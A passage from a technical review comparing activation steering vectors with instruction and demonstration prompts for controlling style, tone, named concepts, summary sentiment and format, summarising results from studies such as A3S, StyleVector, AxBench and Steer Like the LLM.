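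This search makes the vector as strong as it can without visible damage, but doesn't measure similarity to the author or preservation of meaning. In a development test, it reached a StyleCAV score of 0.48, compared with 0.41 for the best fixed strength, but similarity in meaning was lower (0.69 versus 0.76).

### Direct prompting copied the sample

Tran and colleagues tested A3S on 3,600 pairs of Reddit texts and authors, 1,496 pairs from Twitter and 100 pairs with longer texts. They used two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The simplest baseline put the author's sample in the prompt and asked the model to imitate it. Three other prompting methods first turned the sample into a description: STYLL, one that analyses the sample's register, and one that describes the aspects of style that A3S uses. The table gives the Reddit results with Llama. TinyStyler, in the last row, is a small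 separate model trained for style transfer, partly on this Reddit data.

| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning kept | Overlap with sample (ROUGE-L) | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.293 | 0.591 | 23.5 |
| STYLL | 0.636 | 0.545 | 0.541 | 0.092 | 11.9 |
| Register prompt | 0.634 | 0.583 | 0.635 | 0.080 | 10.2 |
| Aspect prompt | 0.654 | 0.558 | 0.597 | 0.111 | 13.7 |
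| Single vector | 0.626 | 0.552 | 0.712 | 0.065 | 2.6 |
| A3S | 0.656 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.039 | 0.9 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |

Direct prompting had by far the highest LUAR score, but largely because it reproduced the sample. Its output was on average more than 23 times as long as the source and kept little of the source's meaning. It copied less with Qwen, but the overlap was still 0.411. These scores are almost no evidence of how well a prompt could transfer style if the model had followed the instruction to rewrite the source.

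The prompts that used descriptions give a fairer comparison, and the size of the vector's lead over them depends on the measure. Across both models and all three datasets, A3S beat the best of these prompts by 0.001 to 0.039 on LUAR and by 0.002 to 0.322 on StyleCAV. On both scales, 0.5 means unrelated and 1 means identical. LUAR was much better than StyleCAV at recognising authors in the Amazon test, so the large StyleCAV gains shouldn't count for more than the small LUAR ones.

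A3S didn't always preserve meaning better than the register prompt, which kept more of it on tweets with both models. The vector can also garble words. In one Reddit example, it changed "Verratti is practically untouchable" to "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!" The author's sample did contain shouting in capitals, but "UNTACHOOL" isn't an English word.

With the three description-based prompts, Llama's outputs were still 10 to 14 times as long as the source, and Qwen's were 13 to 26 times as long. The small models were apparently bad at producing a plain rewrite, and a prompt with a length limit might have done better. In a test with Qwen, letting the model reason before it rewrote lowered the StyleCAV score of all three prompts, for example from 0.58 to 0.42 for STYLL.

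The human study compared A3S with TinyStyler on 70 Reddit items, chosen because they were short, with three people judging each. They preferred A3S in 114 of the 210 judgements and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties. GPT-4.1's judgements also favoured A3S on all three datasets. These results are good evidence that an untrained vector method can beat a small trained model. But the human study didn't include any prompting method, so it doesn't show that readers would prefer steering to prompting.

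### What it costs to build the vector

Each new author requires 16 rewrites of the sample, which took about 28 to 33 seconds. Average token use ranged from 210,000 per author for tweets to 405,000 for Reddit. The software can then store the vector and reuse it.

After that, each Reddit text in the token-use test took roughly 900 tokens, including the search for λ. The register prompt used about 10,300 tokens per text and STYLL about 3,700. A3S would use fewer tokens in total than the register prompt after about 45 texts by the same author, and fewer than STYLL after about 150. This comparison favours the vector, because a prompting system could also store its description of the author and reuse it.

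### Vectors built from a user's history

When a user has written many texts, the comparison also depends on which ones go in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested their method, StyleVector, on Llama-2-7B against prompts containing two of the user's past texts, which a search tool chose for their similarity to the new task. The table gives ROUGE-L scores against what the user actually wrote.

| Task | No examples | Two retrieved texts | Vector |
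|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Writing on a topic | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.136 |
| Reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.283 |

The vector scored at least as high as the retrieved texts on every task, with clear gains on titles and tweets and almost none on abstracts and headlines. However, the vector was computed from the user's whole history, while the prompt contained only two texts. ROUGE-L also rises with any change that brings the wording closer to the real answer, including a better format, so it doesn't measure style alone.

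One example does show a steered model reproducing a specific habit. A user often wrote headlines with a colon and the phrase "tips for", and the model produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When the researchers had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines without colons and recomputed the vector from them, the model's new headline had no colon.

StyleVector needed about 0.01 MB of storage per user, compared with 17 MB for a fine-tuned adapter. It was faster than retrieval for abstracts (15.6 seconds per query, compared with 18.9) but slower for reviews (11.8 seconds, compared with 8.2).

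*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* compares the methods more evenly, giving each five past texts. Its own method, GLASS, adds two vectors. One captures the user's general style, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. The other depends on the kind of task, since the same person may write differently in different situations. On headlines, the vectors did much better than the demonstrations, though all the scores were low. A GPT-5 judge rated personalisation at 1.12 out of 5 with no examples, 1.16 with five random demonstrations, 1.29 with retrieved ones, 1.95 with StyleVector and 2.09 with GLASS.

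The demonstrations may have failed for reasons other than style. On paper titles, five random demonstrations reduced ROUGE-L from 0.388 to 0.138. Such a large drop suggests that the model, Llama-3-8B, often stopped giving usable titles. A prompt that kept the output in the right format might have reduced the gap.

*Fints* (2025) builds a new vector for each query, giving more weight to the most relevant parts of the user's history. In the GPT-5 ratings, it did slightly better than StyleVector on two tasks and worse on the other two.

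### When demonstrations help

Demonstrations clearly worked in a larger study of ordinary writers. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a text from a summary, with either no examples or five random samples by the same author. The study used news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs by 400 people. The table shows how often a classifier placed the imitated author among its top five guesses for texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

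| Type of text | No examples | Five examples | Author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Reddit | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

The other three models tested both ways also improved on all four types of text. Results also improved on a separate test of whether the same person appeared to have written the generated text and the author's real one. The study didn't include steering. It shows that demonstrations can work better than giving no examples, which they didn't do on the scientific abstracts.

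Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Demonstrations helped least with news, which is the closest of the four types to scientific abstracts. Wang and colleagues also used larger models and five samples instead of three. Their main measures don't detect wording copied from the samples, so copying may account for some of the improvement.

Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference, but the choice of examples mattered. When Wang and colleagues picked samples on the same topic as the target text, top-five accuracy for emails fell from 69% to 36% on average over three models. They suggest that samples from a narrow range of topics show less of the author's style. If so, the retrieved texts in the StyleVector comparison may have been poor demonstrations. In the GPT-5 ratings, however, retrieved samples did better than random ones.

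The consistency of the samples may matter too. Gupta and Ishihara found that authors whose own reviews resembled one another were easier to imitate, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.66 for five of the six models. How much an author's writing differed from other people's made no reliable difference.

### How large the vector's advantage is

The clearest estimate comes from the scientific abstracts, where the computed vector beat demonstrations by 6.4 points for seen authors and 7.9 for unseen ones. About half of this gap arose because demonstrations did worse than using no examples, which the vector beat by only 3.5 and 3.3 points. On Reddit, tweets and longer texts, A3S beat prompts based on descriptions by at most 0.039 on LUAR, the more reliable of the two embedding measures.

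These results support choosing a vector over a simple demonstration prompt on a small model, especially if copying would be a problem. They don't show that vectors beat good demonstrations, because all the direct comparisons used models with 3 to 8 billion weights and fairly basic prompts. Several obvious alternatives are missing:

- **Full pairs.** The prompt could show each sample paper's outline, the model's default abstract and the author's own abstract. This would give the demonstrations the same information as the computed vector.
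- **A ban on copying.** An instruction not to reuse sentences could be combined with a filter that rejects outputs with too much overlap. Gupta and Ishihara's results suggest that the instruction alone would work for some models and not others.
- **Varied samples and a length limit.** The prompt could include samples on different topics and state how long the rewrite should be.
- **Both methods together.** A vector could set the general style while demonstrations supply details such as favourite phrases.

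The full pairs are the most important of these, because without them the experiment on abstracts can't separate the benefit of steering from the benefit of the extra outlines.

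## Tone, word tasks and named concepts: where vectors and prompts each do better

Imitating an author changes tone, vocabulary and sentence structure at once, so studies of a single change make it easier to see when a vector works better than a prompt. Their results vary with the kind of task and with whether the prompt contained demonstrations or only an instruction.

### Tone and word tasks on Llama 2

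In 2024, Brumley and colleagues tested in-context vectors and function vectors on the same six tasks, mostly with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Four were word tasks: giving a word's opposite, giving a synonym, capitalising the first letter and naming a country's capital. In the other two, which concerned tone, the model had to respond to a toxic sentence without toxic language or to a negative review with positive text. The baseline was the same model with neither a vector nor demonstrations.

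Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on every word task but worse on both tone tasks. On the sentiment task, the model gave positive replies less often with function vectors than without steering.

The performance of the in-context vectors depended heavily on the format of the examples. Without a vector, the model capitalised 28.8% of words correctly. An in-context vector built from examples in the original method's format scored 25.9%, which was no help. Using pairs that shared a question and differed only in the answer raised the score to 66.5%, still below the function vector's 97.1%.

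On the tone tasks, this question-and-answer format steered the model strongly but produced poor text. Positive replies rose from 23.8% to 86.5%, while generation entropy fell from 3.52 to 2.37. Generation entropy measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences in a text, so it falls when a model repeats itself. The researchers scored only replies with an entropy above 2.0, so the 86.5% excludes the most repetitive ones. For the main comparison, they went back to plain pairs of negative and positive sentences, which gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering.

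Classifiers scored the tone of each reply without using the input, so nothing checked whether the reply kept the input's meaning. In one review, a customer complained about a car rental company's prices and clueless staff. The steered model answered "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!", which reverses the customer's claims as well as the tone.

Function vectors may fail on tone because they come from only a few attention heads. The 20 most important heads had a large combined effect on naming capitals but a small one on removing toxicity. The choice of layer also affected the results. Moving the vectors from their usual place to the middle of the model raised average performance on the tone tasks by 10%, and using two middle layers raised it by up to 21%.

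Brumley and colleagues concluded that neither of the vector methods they compared could generally replace in-context learning. On simple word tasks, though, vectors can work nearly as well as demonstrations. The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that demonstrations gave.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) offers a possible reason vectors can partly replace demonstrations. Adding demonstrations made models more accurate, and in 14 of 17 tasks accuracy rose with the number or output strength of certain attention heads. Strengthening those heads' output also corrected some wrong answers. Adding demonstrations and applying a vector built from attention heads may therefore work partly through the same components.

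### Named concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a different task, in which the model had to answer an ordinary request while bringing in a usually unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from a public list of labels for features that sparse autoencoders had found in Google's Gemma models. The researchers drew four sets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

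For each concept, the vector methods had 144 example texts, half of them containing the concept. The prompt they were compared with was an instruction that a language model had written for the concept, with no examples. In a typical case from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the instruction is to include references to programming constructs even where they are irrelevant, and the user asks how to make a cake.

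Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while an otherwise perfect answer that never mentions the concept gets 0. A vector therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept's name or by leaving the text almost unchanged.

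| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |

The prompt scored two to seven times as high as the mean difference, even though the vector methods had more tuning. The researchers tried 14 vector strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the requests and scored it on the other half, but they gave the prompt a single attempt. Only the trained vector came close to the prompt's score, and only on the smaller model.

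The way the researchers built the examples may have hurt the mean difference's performance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model wrote those without it. For a programming concept, the texts with the concept answered programming requests, but 70% of those without it answered requests for ordinary text. The difference between the two averages would then also include differences in genre and in the two models' writing habits.

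Results from Xenos and colleagues suggest that such impurities account for only part of the gap. On 50 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B, their version of the mean difference scored 0.48. Filtering out directions that the concept shared with other classes raised this to 0.84, but a short instruction scored 1.03.

Other groups have also narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought sparse autoencoder features close to a fine-tuned model's score by selecting and labelling them better. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues report a training method that makes vectors competitive with prompting.

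The prompt's advantage may also shrink in a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations on five concepts with Qwen3-8B and measured the share of replies that were fluent and contained the concept. The share fell from 91% to 71% with an instruction in the system prompt, from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector, and from 36% to 10% with the ordinary mean difference, as the model got stuck repeating itself. Five concepts is a small sample, but the result gives some reason to test any method over a whole conversation.

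### Why a named concept is a different test from style

AxBench favours instructions more than many style tasks do, because a prompt can fully specify a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge by naming it, whereas many styles are hard to name. Diallo and colleagues argue that vectors can reproduce differences between collections of text even when people struggle to describe them. If that is right, a vector computed from examples contains information about a style that an instruction would miss, though it has no such advantage for a named concept.

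Named concepts and tone also differ in where they should appear in the text. If the concept is a bridge, a reply about cake needs to mention it only once or twice, at a suitable point. A steering vector usually pushes the model towards the bridge at every token, even where the reply should be about flour and eggs. A constant push suits formality much better, because formality should affect nearly every sentence.

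Many of AxBench's concepts are also narrow. Wu, Arora and colleagues note that the labels are skewed towards individual words and tokens and miss more abstract properties. The benchmark is good evidence that an instruction beats a mean difference at getting a model to bring up a given subject, but much weaker evidence about tone or rhythm. It also doesn't show how demonstrations would have done, since the 72 positive examples for each concept never appeared in a prompt.

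### Emotion and personality against a short instruction

Xenos and colleagues ran the same methods on tasks closer to style. For emotion, the models had to complete neutral writing tasks, such as a short story about grocery shopping, while expressing a given emotion. For personality, they had to answer in line with one of five traits, such as extraversion. The prompt used for comparison was a single sentence like "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." A language model scored the results from 0 to 100.

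| Model | Emotion: instruction | Emotion: mean difference | Personality: instruction | Personality: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3 | 58.6 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3 | 61.9 | 85.8 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.7 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 77.2 |

The ordinary mean difference won clearly in only one of these six comparisons, personality on Gemma. The filtered vector beat the instruction in all six, but by widely varying margins. On Qwen, it won by nearly 14 points for emotion (scoring 80.1) but by only half a point for personality (86.3). So the claim that vectors are better at tone holds for the filtered method but not for the ordinary mean difference. Zhu and Zhu's tests of Prefix Steering are consistent with this, since short instructions did well on sentiment and politeness.

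The comparison probably understates what a prompt can do. The researchers tuned the vector's strength for every emotion and trait, and reported its strongest effect among settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85. The instruction was one fixed sentence without examples, and a prompt that described how an angry narrator talks might have scored higher. In a separate study, 23 people rated texts from AxBench and put the vector methods in the same order as the automatic judge did. They didn't rate any prompted texts, so only automatic scores support the lead over prompting.

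### Which styles a vector can produce

Style includes more than emotion and personality. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed mean-difference vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tuned the layer and strength for each preference and had a language model score how clearly the output showed it.

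Six traits were among the ten steered most effectively on both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten steered least effectively on both: rhyme, screenplays, tweets, a question-and-answer structure, third-person narration and conditional sentences. The researchers point out that the successful traits are close to how models already write, or affect the text as a whole. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, where adding a constant vector helps little.

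This study did not compare the vectors with a prompt, but the researchers made the vectors by instructing each model to write in the style and keeping only texts in which a judge found it. The models could therefore write at least some rhyming text when asked to, yet the vectors computed from such texts steered poorly. For rhyme and similar devices, an instruction is probably the better choice.

Many traits were also weaker when the models wrote summaries and emails than when they answered short questions. Second-person narration and headers did badly on both models, while tweet style came out more strongly than it had in the short answers. A different model judged these longer tasks on a different scale, so the judging may explain part of the change.

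Combining traits caused further losses. With two vectors at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four, the text showed little or no sign of the traits under most methods. A prompt can list four preferences, though the study didn't measure how well the models would follow them.

### Sentiment, topic and readability in summaries

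Summaries are a harder test of control than open-ended writing because a summary has to stay true to its source. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) compared vectors, instructions and both together on thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

The researchers computed each vector as a mean difference over contrast pairs, using about 100 pairs for sentiment and readability, and 49 pairs of topic descriptions for each topic. To produce negative sentiment or complex language, they subtracted the vector. The instructions added a phrase to the request for a summary, such as "using simple and easy to understand language", and contained no examples. The table gives results for news articles with the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion weights.

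| Goal and measure | Neutral prompt | Instruction | Vector, strength 1 | Vector, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Negative sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Focus on a topic (higher is more) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Simpler language (US school grade) | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| More complex language (US school grade) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 14.3 |

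At strength 1, the vector and the instruction had similar effects, except that the instruction was better at making the language more complex. The vector did better than the instruction on sentiment and topic only at strength 2, where the quality of the text fell. A language model scored the summaries from 0 to 1. Their faithfulness to the source was 0.93 without steering, 0.92 at strength 1 and 0.69 at strength 2, while fluency fell from 0.98 to 0.93 and then to 0.45. These scores appear to come from summaries steered for readability, so the loss may differ for sentiment. Instructions had hardly any effect on quality.

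Stronger steering for sentiment also changed the facts in the summaries. One article was about Finnair, which people had criticised on social media for wrongly claiming that it didn't fly over Ukraine. The unsteered summary included the criticism, but at a strength of 1.5 towards positive sentiment, the summary said that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

On larger models, the two methods gave about equal control. Both improved with size, but prompting improved more. The AxBench scores show a similar pattern. At layer 20, the prompt gained 0.34 points between the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight models, and the mean difference gained 0.14.

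Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining an instruction with a vector. With Gemma 3 12B, the combination shifted average sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. Since stronger steering damages the summaries more, a user who wants a marked change in tone can get it more safely by instructing the model and adding a weak vector. Above a strength of 1, though, the combination damaged the summaries more than steering alone.

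### When the prompt contains many demonstrations

The comparisons described since AxBench have all been with instructions. Kurzeja and a co-author at Google DeepMind compared steering with a large number of demonstrations on Gemini 1.5, and reported the results in 2025. They used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The task has little to do with style, but the vector and the prompt used the same 256 training questions.

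The researchers trained their vector in many small steps, rather than computing it as a mean difference, to make the right answer to each question more likely and a wrong answer less likely. On the first version of Gemini 1.5, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting all 256 questions and answers into the prompt raised it by 4. People at the company who tried steering for their own purposes also strongly preferred it to a system prompt.

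The advantage disappeared with the second version of the model. The vector still raised accuracy by 17.6 points to 92.6%, but the 256 demonstrations now brought it to 95%. The newer model was much better at following instructions and learning from examples, and the researchers concluded that the first version had been unusually poor at this. The internal users now preferred the system prompt.

The difference between 92.6% and 95% is only six or seven questions, so the demonstrations may have done no better than the vector. Kurzeja and a co-author also came to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. An apparent improvement on a second dataset turned out to come from reversed labels. They called the overall result "largely negative".

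Xenos and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, scoring written answers on whether they were both true and informative. On Gemma-2-9B, a short instruction lowered the score from 79.5 to 71.9, while the mean-difference vector raised it to 84.8. The models and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison with the Gemini results, but a vector that beats a one-sentence instruction may not beat a few hundred examples in the prompt.

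Most comparisons in the research on style use models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which may be poor at using demonstrations. A vector's lead on such a model could disappear on a better one, as it did on Gemini.

Newer work on combining the methods also suggests that the effects of demonstrations and vectors partly overlap. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) used steering to make synthetic data in low-resource languages more like human writing. Without demonstrations, steering often improved results considerably, in some cases by ten points or more on F1, a measure of classification accuracy. With demonstrations in the prompt, the average gains were smaller for most models, though Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 27B seemed to benefit from the combination. The smaller gains also fit the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, in which a vector adds little once the demonstrations have almost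 determined the model's behaviour.

A vector may keep an advantage over a long prompt, which takes more memory and computation to run. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, calculates that a 100-token instruction takes up about 2.5% of the memory for a context of 4,096 tokens and adds well under 1% to the computation. So small a saving is little reason to replace an instruction with a vector. But memory use grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and 256 worked examples can take up thousands of tokens.

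No one seems to have compared a capable model given dozens of samples of one style in its prompt with the same model steered by a vector computed from those samples.

### Results by kind of task

| Task | Better method | Rival prompt | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word tasks | Demonstrations, though vectors keep much of their effect | Demonstrations | Strong |
| Bringing up a named concept | Instruction | Instruction written by a language model, without examples | Strong against mean differences, weaker against trained vectors |
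| Emotion and personality | Filtered vector; the ordinary mean difference has no consistent lead | One-sentence instruction | Moderate: three small models, automatic scores |
| Sentiment and topic of summaries | Vector on small models, about equal on larger ones; both together are strongest | Short instruction | Moderate: many models, but the vector's lead costs quality |
| Reading level of summaries | About equal for simpler text, instruction for more complex text | Short instruction | Weak: detailed figures for one small model |
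| Formal or informal tone, bullet points | Unknown, but vectors work well | None | No comparison |
| Rhyme, screenplays | Probably an instruction | None | Weak and indirect |
| An author's style | Vector, by a small margin | Three samples, or a description of the style | Moderate: small models and basic prompts |
| Multiple-choice questions about misconceptions | Trained vector on an older model, demonstrations equal or better on a newer one | 256 demonstrations | Moderate: same examples for both, but a flawed dataset |

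## Training a vector to reproduce a prompt's effect

A mean difference is calculated from two sets of texts, without testing whether the resulting vector has the same effect as a good prompt. Another method is to record how an effective prompt changes the model's activations, then train a small add-on to make the same changes without the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) developed this method in *Steer Like the LLM*. Their best trained vectors outscored prompting on personality traits and named concepts, but usually not on format instructions.

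### Measuring what a prompt does

Suppose a model answers a question under an instruction to flatter the user. The researchers run the finished answer through the model twice, once after the full prompt and once after the question alone. The answer's words are the same in both runs, so any difference in their activations comes from the instruction. For token i of the answer, the difference at a given layer is

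Δ(i) = a(i, with instruction) − a(i, without instruction)

Adding Δ(i) to the activation of each token i in the second run would exactly recreate the prompted activations at that layer. A prompt is therefore a form of activation steering that uses a separate vector for each token.

Ordinary steering replaces all these vectors with a single λv. This would be accurate if every Δ(i) had the same direction and length, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that the lengths vary greatly. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, Δ(i) was large at some tokens and very small at others. It was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. They found similar variation with other traits and models.

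In an invented example, a prompt shifts the five tokens of an answer by 8, 0, 0, 1 and 1 along one direction. The constant shift with the smallest squared error is their average, 2. Applying it to every token reduces the total squared error from 66 to 46, so most of the error remains. It also shifts two tokens that the prompt did not shift.

The researchers also measured how much of the shift each layer adds by itself. Earlier researchers had tested layers to choose where to steer, and in eight of nine combinations of model and trait, they had chosen either the last layer that adds a large share of the shift or the layer after it. Measuring a prompt's effect at each layer could therefore narrow the search for a layer to steer.

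### Learning a direction and a strength for each token

The trained version keeps a single direction v but lets the strength depend on the token's activation:

a′(i) = a(i) + λ · s(a(i)) · v

s(a) = max(0, w · a + b)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and b is a single number. Training determines v, w and b, while the user can still change the overall strength λ. In the invented example, if w · a is 9, −3, 0, 2 and 2 for the five tokens and b is −1, then s is 8, 0, 0, 1 and 1, exactly the strengths needed to reproduce the prompt's effect. Such a w can exist in a real model only if the activations contain enough information to predict where the prompt acts.

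For personality traits, the procedure was as follows:

1. Combine 20 questions with five instructions that bring out the trait, and have the model write ten answers to each combination. Do the same with five instructions for the opposite behaviour. This gives 1,000 answers of each kind.
2. Have a language model score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard the failures.
3. Run the remaining answers with and without their instructions.
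4. Adjust v, w and b in many small steps until the steered model, which never receives the instruction, behaves like the prompted one.

There are two ways to define "behaves like". One is to minimise the mean squared error (MSE) between the activations:

loss = Σ over layers of the average of ‖a(steered) − a(prompted)‖²

The other is to maximise the log-likelihood of the prompted answer y to the question x:

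Σ log P(y(i) | x, earlier tokens of y, steering)

The MSE objective requires the model's internal state to match, while the likelihood objective requires only the same output. Heyman and Vandeputte tried both objectives, steering at one layer and at all layers. In the all-layer version, they trained the vectors together, so each was adjusted for the effects of the others. This avoids adding nearly the same shift many times.

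Because the training set contains only successful answers, the vector can end up more reliable than the prompt it came from.

### Results on personality traits

The researchers tuned their methods on apathy and humour, then tested them on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each model wrote ten answers to each of 20 new questions. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers adjusted λ until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score out of 100 at that level of coherence. All the trained vectors in the table use MSE.

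| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

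The all-layer version with varying strength beat the prompt on all three models, though by only about one point on the two Llama models. The mean-difference vector scored less than half as high as the prompt on every model. When the researchers allowed coherence to fall to 80 out of 100, its score rose to between 46 and 75, but the all-layer version then scored at least 96.8.

Varying the strength by token mattered less than the analysis of individual tokens would suggest. At one layer, it raised the trained vector's score by 9 to 25 points. At all layers, varying strength averaged 90.9 over the three models and constant strength averaged 90.2. Later layers apparently redistribute a constant vector's effect to the tokens where it is useful. Most of the improvement over the mean difference therefore came from training and from steering every layer, but these two causes can't be fully separated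 because the study didn't test mean differences at every layer.

The automatic judges that selected the training answers also scored the final ones, which may have favoured the trained vectors. None of the three test traits is purely a matter of style. Sycophancy affects tone, but hallucination concerns whether the content is true.

### Named concepts and format instructions

On AxBench, which asks a model to work an unrelated concept into its answer, the all-layer version scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for the instruction prompt. Answers produced with the vectors expressed the concept more strongly but were less relevant. On the smaller model, they scored 1.06 out of 2 for the concept and 1.43 for relevance, while answers produced with the prompt scored 0.72 and 1.76.

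Training helped much even with a constant vector at one layer. On Gemma-2-9B, such a vector scored 0.903 when trained with MSE, compared with 0.322 for the mean difference. The large gap between prompts and vectors in the original AxBench results was therefore partly due to the method used to compute the vectors. A stronger model wrote the AxBench training texts, so these vectors did not learn only from Gemma's own prompted answers.

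Format instructions were harder to reproduce. Heyman and Vandeputte used IFEval, a benchmark with instructions that a script can check, such as writing in lower case or avoiding commas. The all-layer version trained on likelihood scored higher than the instruction in the prompt on Gemma-2-2B (68.7% against 66.8%), but lower on the other three models, including Gemma-2-9B (71.9% against 85.7%).

Some of these losses come from instructions that contain a number, such as a request for three sections. A single vector for "several sections" can't represent which number the user wants. When the five such instruction types are excluded, the all-layer version beat prompting on three of the four models. For several other types, training barely reduced the MSE, which suggests that the prompt's effect does not lie along a single direction. Likelihood usually worked better than MSE here, probably because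 it doesn't require the steered model to match activations that one direction can't reproduce.

Varying strength was also much more useful for format than for personality. With one layer and likelihood training, Phi-3-mini followed 11.6% of the instructions when steered by a constant vector, about the same as without steering, and 62.8% when the strength varied. The researchers fixed λ at 1 in this test, so tuning it might have improved the constant vector's result.

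### Adding a trained vector to a prompt

A user can combine the vector with the prompt. The table shows the IFEval results when the researchers used the instruction together with the one-layer vector of varying strength, trained on likelihood.

| Model | Accuracy: instruction | Accuracy: vector | Accuracy: both | Coherence: instruction | Coherence: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
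| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The models followed far more instructions with the two methods combined than with either alone. Coherence fell by six points on Mistral-7B and hardly at all on Gemma-2-9B. Braun and colleagues also got their strongest control over summaries by combining the methods, so this pattern holds for both tone and format.

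### How close the imitation comes

A vector can produce the right output even when the model's activations differ from those the prompt produces, as function vectors did. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore measured the distance between the steered and prompted activations, divided by the distance that the prompt moves the activations. A value of 0 means that the steered and prompted activations match exactly, and 1 means that steering brought the activations no closer to the prompted ones.

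For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, the all-layer version trained on MSE had the smallest error. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the prompted activations more closely than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did. The one-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they were applied but below 1 in later layers, so the model partly corrected the unnatural shift.

A trained vector is unlikely to reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, even if it comes close. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. The proof does not establish how close steered activations can come to prompted ones, so it is compatible with the small errors that Heyman and Vandeputte measured.

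A steering vector is also limited because it can only shift activations, while a prompt can change them in more complex ways. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with different questions, such as what topic a story is about and what emotion it expresses, and looked for a fixed rule that turns the activations under one question into those under the other. A plain shift explained part of the change and made the answers more like the target ones, as did a rotation with rescaling. But to nearly recover how the second question grouped the texts or images, they needed a rule that mixes all the activation's numbers. For an activation of 2,560 numbers, such a rule has over six million weights. Changing the question probably requires more reorganisation than changing the tone, so a plain shift may be a better approximation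 for style.

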